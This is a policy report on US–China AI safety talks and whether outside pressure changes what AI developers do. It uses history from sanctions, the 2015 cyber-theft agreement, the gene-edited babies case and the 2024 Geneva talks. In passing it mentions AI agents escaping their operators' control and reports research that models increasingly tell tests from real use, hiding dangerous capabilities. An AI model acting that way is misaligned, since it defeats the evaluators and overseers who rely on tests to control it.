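# US–China dialogue on AI safety, and whether outside pressure changes what AI developers do

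## What counts as pressure, and how to tell whether it worked

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 officials, former officials and scientists from the two countries have met to discuss the technology's dangers. In November 2026 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed worries the two sides share, including attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their operators' control. The companies that build these systems also face a lot of pressure from the press, researchers, foreign governments and rivals. It is hard to tell whether this pressure changes what the companies do, because a company may do the right thing after criticism but for other reasons.

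This report considers two kinds of pressure. Reputational pressure is harm to reputation from publicity, rankings or criticism, without any legal or material penalty. Diplomatic pressure consists of one government's requests, conditions or threats to another, or agreements between them. Either kind counts as having worked only if a developer does more than issue a new statement and changes its behaviour, such as the tests it runs, the models it releases or withholds, or the incidents it reports.

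### The actors

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All of them compete to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Chinese developers in particular have released many models with open weights, which means they publish the model's numerical parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and nobody can undo the release, so pressure to withdraw the model comes too late.

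The two governments oversee these companies differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. The framework is not binding, but Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, and ten days after its release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. They also think the document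 is aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and companies, although it was released with an official English translation. A Chinese safety document may therefore not be a response to foreign concern, even if it looks like one.

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between representatives who can commit their governments. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Official talks can still produce few commitments. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the same summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who cannot commit their governments to anything. Singer himself convenes such talks between American and Chinese AI experts.

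### Four routes to a developer

Chinese and American diplomats have no authority over AI developers in each other's countries, such as OpenAI and Alibaba. Outside pressure therefore has to reach the people who make the decisions, which it could plausibly do in four ways.

Outside pressure can reach AI developers directly, through publicity that managers and staff dislike. In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported complaints that OpenAI had given outside assessors far less access than it promised. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

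Pressure can also take the form of lost business, if customers or investors take the criticism seriously enough to leave. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in a May 2026 report that governments use their position as buyers to signal demand for safe and secure AI (CNAS, 2026). This would put pressure on a developer only if the government were prepared to buy elsewhere.

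The developer's own government can also act on the pressure. Diplomacy mostly depends on this route, and foreign critics of China tried it over cyber theft and gene editing well before AI. Ahead of the Trump–Xi meeting of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would affect a developer if either government then made such tests a condition of release.

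Finally, developers copy one another. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

In practice the routes overlap, but it helps to distinguish them because each would produce a different pattern of change. If publicity caused the change, the company in the headlines should change its practices and competitors with less coverage should not. If a government caused it, all the companies under that government should change at about the same time. With imitation, one company would change first and others would follow, regardless of press coverage. Imitation also makes it easy to overcount successes. If five companies copy a sixth, that is at most one success for outside pressure, and none if the sixth acted for its own reasons.

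### Five questions

Scholars of economic sanctions have argued for decades over when to credit pressure with a result. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, or 34 per cent. Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only five as successes. Of the other 35, he argued that 18 were settled by military force or a foreign-backed coup, that in eight the target never made the concession, and that six were ordinary trade disputes. He could not decide the remaining three.

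Pape's standard has three parts. The target must concede a significant part of what the other side demanded, the pressure must come before the concession, and no more credible explanation may exist. For AI developers two further conditions seem necessary, since so much of the record consists of promises, and promises are cheap and can lapse. That gives five questions:

1. Did the change follow the pressure?
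2. Does the change match what the other side asked for?
3. Was it costly?
4. Did it last?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

Timing is harder to interpret when several pressures arrive together. When an economic threat and a military threat came within days of each other, Pape accepted only credible statements from the decision-makers of the time as evidence of which had mattered. Without such statements, he coded the case as indeterminate. AI developers often face a security incident, bad press and a rival's pledge within the same few weeks, so some of their cases will also be indeterminate.

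Whether the response matches the request matters because targets tend to offer less than was asked. Pape's example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France demanded international control of the canal and its tolls. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, refused and agreed only to let foreign ships use their own pilots, under the final authority of an Egyptian pilot. Pape did not count that as a concession.

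On cost, a 2023 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University is useful. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and distinguishes four kinds:

- A public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands.
- Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost.
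- An obligation to submit to continuing verification brings instalment costs, which fall due later.
- Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, since the developer may earn it back.

The public commitment is the weakest of these for this report's purposes. Making one requires no immediate sacrifice, and breaking it has consequences only if somebody notices and objects.

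The effects of pressure also differ in how long they last. If a developer delays a model for a month under criticism and then publishes the weights, the delay may be worth having, for instance if others use the month to repair their defences. But it is not a lasting change in how the developer decides on releases.

The last question is the hardest, and Elliott objected to Pape's answer to it. She said that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, and that Pape was attacking it for failing to show that they caused the outcome. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, stood by his findings. Elliott has a point, since few decisions have a single cause, and a rule that credits pressure only when nothing else could explain the result will miss cases where pressure made the difference. But "contributed" can cover almost anything. A reasonable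 middle course is to accept a contribution when somebody can name what the pressure changed, such as an earlier date, a wider test, or the holding back of a release that the company would otherwise have gone ahead with.

### The selection problem

Even if nearly all the states or companies that sign an agreement keep it, the agreement may not have changed what they do. Lupu, in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, starts from the lawyer Louis Henkin's famous remark that nations nearly always keep their obligations under international law, and asks whether they would have behaved the same way without the law.

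Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the classic case for this doubt in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states comply with most treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and had inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the inference, because states choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. To judge a treaty, one likewise has to know its depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

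A promise can have high compliance but little effect. In a hypothetical case, ten developers promise to test every new model for a particular dangerous capability before release. A year later nine of them run the test, and the organisers announce 90 per cent compliance. But six of the nine were already running it when they signed, and two more had hired the staff and set a starting date. Only one had no such plans and began because of the promise. Eight of the ten would have tested anyway, so the promise raised the share of developers testing by 10 percentage points, from 80 to 90 per cent.

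The example also shows why people can disagree in good faith about the size of an effect. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, either the situation at signing or a projection of the trend before it. Six developers were testing at signing, and compared with that number, the promise seems to have led three more to test. If the projection includes the two that were already on their way to testing, the promise accounts for only one.

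Suppose the ten instead make a harder promise, to withhold any model that fails the test. None of them would have done this unprompted, so if four keep the promise, compliance drops to 40 per cent but the effect rises to 40 points. Most observers would call this agreement a failure and the other a success, even though this one had the larger effect.

Most of the historical cases that Downs and colleagues cite are easy ones, in which the agreement required little change from the states that signed it. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic arms froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at existing levels, when the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those they had started. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. One harder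 case is the later START treaty, which cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate over it because the baseline was the behaviour of the Soviet political system, which had ceased to exist.

They also explain why agreements that require large changes should be rare when nobody enforces them. In their model, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to lower it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If rivalry over AI has this structure, an agreement with no penalties can survive only if it requires little. The argument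 does not apply where the parties want the same thing and only need to coordinate, and it is not obvious in advance which parts of AI safety are like that.

Comparing developers who signed with those who did not does not solve the problem. If the first example also included ten developers who refused to sign, two of whom test anyway, comparing 90 with 20 per cent would credit the promise with 70 points, when its real effect was 10. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) looked for this error in research on an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty that limits restrictions on payments abroad. After correcting for the conditions that lead states to accept the obligation, she found that the obligation itself did little to constrain them. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen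 its members and constrain them, and they disputed her statistical method. They are surely right that a treaty can do both, since the promise in the example attracted developers who already meant to test and also led one other to do so.

### Signing, publishing and doing

An official signing a declaration or a company publishing a policy does not by itself change what happens to a model, but an engineer running a test and stopping a release does. Published policies are now common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management remains voluntary. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

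OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic shows how a company's pledge can differ from what it does. In September, Altman spoke of "employee level" access for outside evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI into it, but judges that it does not meet Altman's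 commitment. A tally of pledges made in September would have recorded a full match with Anthropic, but a fair assessment in late November would have recorded only a partial match.

That gap came to light because the assessors' terms became public, but much else inside the laboratories does not. CNAS (2025) warns that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise, and that what they voluntarily tell the US government will probably be insufficient as they have more to lose from openness. Companies also use models internally, where the public may never see what goes wrong. Even a test that a developer runs in good faith may mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

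Secrecy can hide both the successes and the failures of outside pressure. A developer that quietly shelved a model after foreign criticism would leave no public trace. A developer that dropped a model because it was too expensive to run could claim it had acted out of caution. What the decision-makers said to each other at the time would distinguish these cases, but it is usually in internal messages that outsiders cannot read.

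## Pressure on China before AI: cyber theft, gene editing and human rights

Foreigners pressed China to change its conduct long before its AI models became a concern. Three of those disputes, over hacking for trade secrets, the editing of human embryos, and human rights, left enough evidence to judge the results. The hacking dispute is the closest to AI because it also set the US and Chinese governments against each other over a technology that both use in secret, and because it produced a short written promise.

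### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In February 2013 American security researchers published the APT1 report, which traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Beijing called such accusations irresponsible. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the company behind the APT1 report, argues that the publicity helped Washington confront China, but that the momentum soon faded when Edward Snowden leaked documents about America's own spying.

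The US government then turned to penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time the United States had charged another government's personnel with commercial cyber espionage. In August it charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of military aircraft technology. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies. On 16 September, nine days before he and Xi announced their agreement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

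The agreement was narrow. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies, or theft that a government could claim not to know about. The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They did not specify a penalty for violations or appoint an inspector. In the Obama administration's official transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama promised to watch whether actions followed the words and kept the option of sanctions. He also accepted Xi's caveat that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion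 people.

Successful break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The figures come from FireEye, which examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall in two years, and said that security executives and government advisers believed Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

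But the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise. FireEye did see a further drop just before his visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment. This is the selection problem again, since Xi promised to give up something his hackers were already doing less of.

The timing fits the indictments much better than the agreement. It is also slight evidence against publicity alone as the cause, because the PLA unit was exposed in February 2013 and the numbers had still not fallen by April 2014. That evidence is limited, though, because Snowden's leaks had weakened the effect of the publicity in the meantime, and FireEye lists exposure among the causes of the decline, along with American penalties and changes inside China.

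Those changes inside China are the main rival explanation. Since 2012 Xi had been cracking down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for private ends, and a military hacker who stole designs for a friendly company would have been an obvious target. In February 2014 he took personal charge of a new leading group on internet security. In December 2015 he reorganised the PLA and gathered its cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force, but that was too late to have started the decline. If these reforms caused most of the fall, China cut back on theft mainly because Xi wanted control over his own hackers, and American pressure played a smaller part.

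The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye counts only the break-ins it detects, largely through its customers, and investigators often find a break-in months after it starts, so the count will be too low for its final months. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group replaced many of its tools and added ways of evading detection. Better concealment may explain part of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of such a large one. Another group seems to have stopped attacking organisations in the United States and gone after targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters of a flurry of new espionage against Russian agencies and technology firms. FireEye concluded that the threat had become "less voluminous but more focused".

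It was also hard to say what would count as a breach of the 2015 promise. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group broke into an American technology company and collected files on navigational software. Both an army and a manufacturer could use such files, but the promise forbade taking them only if they were meant for the manufacturer. Nobody outside the Chinese government could know who they were meant for.

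American officials soon concluded that the theft had resumed, or had never stopped. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that Beijing was still using hackers to obtain American companies' secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official of the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies and firms that manage other companies' networks. It said that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that the hacking ran from 2006 to 2018, which would mean that this group never stopped. China denied the charges. Washington was by then looking for grounds to impose tariffs, but several American allies publicly backed the accusation.

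Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. That seems right about the agreement, but American pressure as a whole did somewhat better. The threat of sanctions probably led to the promise, and the indictments may have hastened or deepened a decline that Xi's reforms would have caused in some form anyway. By the American account, any improvement was gone within about three years.

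### The gene-edited babies

In the case of He Jiankui, foreign critics wanted the same thing as most Chinese scientists and officials. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, was recruiting couples to try to create gene-edited babies. The Associated Press soon reported his claim that a woman had already given birth to edited twin girls. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. The embryos were healthy, and doctors already had safer ways to stop an HIV-positive father from infecting his children.

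Scientists inside and outside China condemned the experiment almost at once. On 26 November more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed an open letter that called it crazy and warned that it would severely damage the reputation of Chinese research. Two days later He Jiankui defended his work at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, and the organisers called it irresponsible and contrary to international norms. By then Chinese health officials had ordered an inquiry, and on 29 November the Ministry of Science and Technology ordered a halt to his work.

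In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had pursued personal fame, avoided supervision and used forged ethics papers, and his university dismissed him. On 30 December a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and gave his colleagues lighter sentences. Ministry rules from 2003 had forbidden the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use a law meant for unlicensed doctors.

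China's legislature then closed the gap with two legal changes. The new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires medical research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force from March 2021, made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2022 the Communist Party and the government issued joint guidance on the ethics of science and technology. In 2023 ten government bodies issued ethics review rules that require an extra expert review for certain risky projects, including some kinds of highly autonomous AI. These changes match what the critics wanted and have lasted, so this case does better than the cyber agreement on both counts.

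Foreign journalists broke the story of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies on the eve of an international meeting, so officials could not deal with him quietly. In their open letter, Chinese scientists themselves worried about how the affair looked abroad. Without the foreign coverage, the inquiry might have come later or stayed inside the university.

China's domestic reasons for punishing He Jiankui were at least as strong as the foreign pressure. Chinese scientists condemned his experiment before the Hong Kong summit opened, and many ordinary people were furious online. A scandal over substandard vaccines for Chinese children had broken only four months earlier, so the health authorities had good reason to show that they could control medicine. He Jiankui had also broken Chinese rules and deceived Chinese hospitals. The government wants obedience from its scientists, so it would probably have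 punished him even without foreign attention.

The criminal law is harder to attribute to foreign pressure. It came two years after the scandal, during a broad overhaul of biosecurity law that the COVID-19 pandemic had made urgent, and the record does not show that lawmakers were responding to a particular foreign demand. Foreign opinion therefore gets credit for exposing the experiment and speeding up the response, and perhaps for some of the response's thoroughness. It may matter more that the state gave up little by making the change. No ministry or major industry depended on making edited babies, and nearly all of the burden fell on He and his colleagues.

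Several American scientists knew of He's plans beforehand, and some of them privately told him not to go ahead, but he did anyway. None of them alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. Any influence foreign scientists had came after the news was out.

### Human rights and the problem of the hostile critic

Foreign critics of China's human rights record ask for things that the Communist Party often sees as threats to its rule. The Party can also use their criticism to its advantage. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, ran two online survey experiments to test how such criticism affects Chinese public opinion.

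In early 2016 he surveyed 1,200 internet users. Some read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. Others read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read neither. The African Union's criticism had no effect. The American criticism made people 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say women's rights in China were not good enough, and 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition to improve them. For comparison, women and men differed by about 12 points on the women's rights question.

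The second experiment, in early 2018, used a new sample of 1,211 people and material that looked more like real news. Respondents read a story in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, about a fictional women's foundation. One version mentioned only the foundation's work, another reported that the authorities had closed it, and a third reported the closure in a story about American demands to reopen the foundation. Gruffydd-Jones then asked people whether they would "like" an activist group's post on the social network Weibo, and which of four organisations should receive a $150 donation.

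News of the closure alone slightly helped the activists. The share of people who thought respect for women's rights was inadequate rose from 40.4 to 47.7 per cent, and the share who chose a women's group for the donation rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent. When the news came with American demands, people became 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group and 9.5 points less willing to like the post. More of them gave the money to a group that defends China's claims in the South China Sea. The demands apparently led people to see the story as being about rivalry with America rather than about women.

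The backlash disappeared in both experiments when the American criticism targeted only China's leaders, not the Chinese people. This finding has limited practical use because Chinese censors usually block criticism of the leaders. The samples were also richer, more urban and better educated than China's population as a whole, and women's rights are a milder subject than torture or Tibet. But the reaction was strongest among patriotic people who were otherwise liberal and well educated, a group that Chinese activists might hope to win support from.

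Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. A partner's criticism is believable because the partner risks something by speaking, and it is hard to ignore because the target wants to keep the partnership. A rival risks little and has an obvious motive to do harm, so the target can dismiss its criticism, and leaders who defy it gain support at home. Terman told UChicago News that governments therefore tend to shame where it is least likely to help, because they risk less by condemning an enemy than a friend.

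Foreign criticism can also backfire in the United States. According to Keen's (2025) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman found that Americans largely supported international human-rights criticism until it was aimed at their own country, when it made them less willing to mobilise for the same norms. Keen agrees with most of her argument but warns against concluding that silence is safer. During a famine in Sudan in the late 1980s, reluctance to shame the government did great harm, and later public exposure helped to end the famine.

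The surveys measure public opinion, but Chinese officials can give way to foreign pressure without asking the public. Gruffydd-Jones has also studied how officials respond. According to the magazine Inkstick, he used a database of Chinese political prisoners from 1994 to 2017 to compare the outcome of each case with the attention it had received from rights groups, major foreign media and the US State Department. He found that attention did not shorten sentences once a court had passed them, but that international outcries did make police more likely to release detainees on bail without a trial. In March 2015, for instance, police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment, then released them on bail after 37 days of protest from the United States, the European Union and others. State media had said almost nothing about the case, so the authorities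 could release the women without appearing to give in.

An episode from 2020 fits Terman's theory even better. African governments complained that people in Guangzhou were discriminating against Africans during the pandemic. Within weeks the city forbade hotels, shops and restaurants to refuse customers because of their race. Chinese media had mostly ignored or censored the complaints, but Chinese embassies across Africa published the new rules. Beijing wanted to stay friends with the African governments, and it gave up little by making the concession.

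### Johnston's evidence for membership

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, made a more hopeful case in *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international institutions between 1980 and 2000. He argued that regular participation changed Chinese conduct in three ways. Diplomats copied the procedures of the institutions they had joined, some came to believe in their purpose, and China sometimes gave way because it wanted the other members' approval or feared standing alone.

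Johnston's hardest case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests when it stopped in July 1996, against more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban would freeze it in an inferior position. Its negotiators had at first tried to keep a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions and to make inspections difficult to start. Yet China signed in September 1996. Johnston found no threat or payment large enough to explain this, but he did find that China was concerned about its image, especially among the developing countries it claimed to speak for, most of which wanted the treaty.

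Sceptics point out that China finished its last series of tests before signing the treaty and has never ratified it. But the United States hasn't ratified it either, and a state that cared only about military advantage would have had good reason to keep testing. A permanent end to testing by the party that was behind looks fairly deep, as Downs and colleagues define depth.

Johnston's evidence on persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that began in 1994. China joined warily, suspecting that others would use the forum against it. Over the following years, the Chinese officials who handled the forum grew more comfortable with multilateral security talks and argued for them at home. This is weaker evidence than a halt to nuclear tests because it concerns what officials said and wrote. China's behaviour in the South China Sea since then is also a reason to doubt how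 far the change of mind spread beyond the foreign ministry.

Johnston and Terman disagree less than it seems. The pressure that influenced China on nuclear testing came largely from states whose good opinion it valued, in a body where it had a seat, and concerned a rule that would also bind its rivals. American condemnation of China's human rights record has none of these features.

### Whom China might listen to on AI, and about what

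This record suggests that public American criticism of Chinese AI developers will achieve little by itself and may do harm. Chinese officials can present it as an attempt to hold China back, and they have started to. Kimmel mentions a recent Chinese state media article claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. American pressure is more likely to work if it is private and backed by a penalty that Beijing believes in. It was both in the weeks before the 2015 agreement, although the resulting promise did not hold. Public criticism should come where possible from countries that buy Chinese models or whose support China wants at the United Nations, and from Chinese scientists, who were the quickest and most credible critics of He Jiankui.

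If Americans react to foreign criticism as Terman's respondents did, a Chinese campaign against an American developer would also mostly help that developer's allies in Washington. However, Gruffydd-Jones found that a plain report of the women's centre's closure, without condemnation, mildly raised concern. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) argues that authoritarian propaganda about abuses in liberal states may make human-rights norms more salient. Chinese coverage of American AI accidents, even if gloating in tone, might similarly lead Chinese readers to ask what their own companies are doing.

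China gave way most completely where it had least to lose. Progress therefore seems likely on testing whether models can help with biological weapons, keeping dangerous tools from criminals and reporting accidents. Much progress seems unlikely on requests to slow the development of stronger models or stop releasing open weights, since both activities serve China's industrial policy. The nuclear test ban shows that Beijing will sometimes accept a real sacrifice, but the other nuclear powers were giving up tests at the same time. These cases offer no such precedent for a request that only Chinese developers hold back. If a leading Chinese company cancelled a planned release after American criticism alone, that would be good evidence against this argument.

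Whether outsiders can detect a broken promise depends on what the promise covers. FireEye could count intrusions because they happened on other people's computers, seismic stations can pick up a nuclear explosion from far away, and the world learned of the edited twins because He Jiankui wanted to be famous. AI developers do much of what matters on their own computers, where no victim or instrument would detect it. Models with published weights are the exception, since anyone can test them after release. Until outsiders can check more than that, a promise should at least name an act, such as running a particular test and publishing the result before release. A promise about why a government or company builds its models would have the same defect as the 2015 agreement, which depended on the intruder's purpose. Even if FireEye had watched an intruder collect the files, no one could show that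 the intruder had broken the agreement.

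## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first substantive commitment on AI that American and Chinese leaders made to each other. Outsiders can hardly check it, just as they could not check the promise about commercial hacking. The two governments had held only one official meeting on AI in the year before the commitment, in Geneva, and it went badly.

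### How AI reached the leaders' agenda

Biden's officials wanted the two presidents to discuss AI safety, but at first Beijing did not. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council (NSC), describes the response as a "cold shoulder" in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* Competition over AI was intensifying, and Chinese officials resented US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

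Gewirtz gives two reasons why Beijing eventually agreed to discuss the subject. Other countries were looking to the two strongest powers for leadership, and Chinese officials realised they had little to lose by doing so. Johnston's account of the nuclear test ban describes a similar concern for how China looks to other countries, though in the case Gewirtz describes, China had agreed only to talk. Gewirtz was on the American side and is inferring Chinese motives, and he leaves open whether his colleagues "wore them down or won them over".

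Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Americans had also hoped for some agreement on nuclear weapons. Experts had told Breaking Defense before the summit that this could be a key point of agreement (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023), but neither Biden's comments nor the White House summary mentioned it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the leaders set up no formal discussions on the matter. Instead, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

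The nuclear question therefore had its own channel, at a higher level than the Geneva meeting. The conversations between Sullivan and Wang are at least as likely to have produced the later nuclear statement as the Geneva meeting, though *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the meeting.

### One day in Geneva

Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks. The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led US officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and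 Oceania, led a delegation that also included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The Americans wanted to compare views on the technical risks of the most advanced systems. US officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Americans also sought a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, an exchange of information on testing, and a Chinese commitment to human involvement in nuclear command.

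Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Center told WVIA that his counterparts were courteous but had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage" (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

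The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the Geneva discussion "candid and constructive" but said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and recorded a stern protest against American restrictions. Sullivan later wrote that the talks produced no significant results, although both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

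The Americans treated AI safety as a technical problem that rivals could discuss separately from their rivalry, but the Chinese saw it as a request for caution from a country that was already withholding advanced chips from them. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The Americans had also refused in advance to negotiate on the subject the Chinese most wanted to raise, so neither delegation had much reason to engage with the other's agenda.

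The Chinese delegation included the science ministry and the country's most powerful AI regulator, and two policy officials led the American one, so the meeting was not simply between engineers and diplomats. The two sides differed more clearly in who led them. At a June 2024 conference, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, the journalist Ellen Nakashima put it to Chhabra that his counterpart did not run Chinese AI policy. Chhabra didn't dispute this, and said the two sides first had to find out whether they held similar views of where the technology was going.

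The named witnesses to the talks are also mostly American, and they had reason to blame the other side. Nextgov reported that a senior American official said before the meeting, "We are in a competition to shape the rules of the road." Center's charge that China was seeking an advantage therefore applies in part to his own government.

### From refusal to a shared sentence

The United States promised in 2022 that AI would never control its nuclear weapons, and Britain and France followed. Shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department arms control official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. Beijing had little to gain from accepting. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) suggested that China might look as if Washington had coaxed it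 into a promise the Americans had already made. The chip restrictions may also have encouraged Beijing to hold out for concessions.

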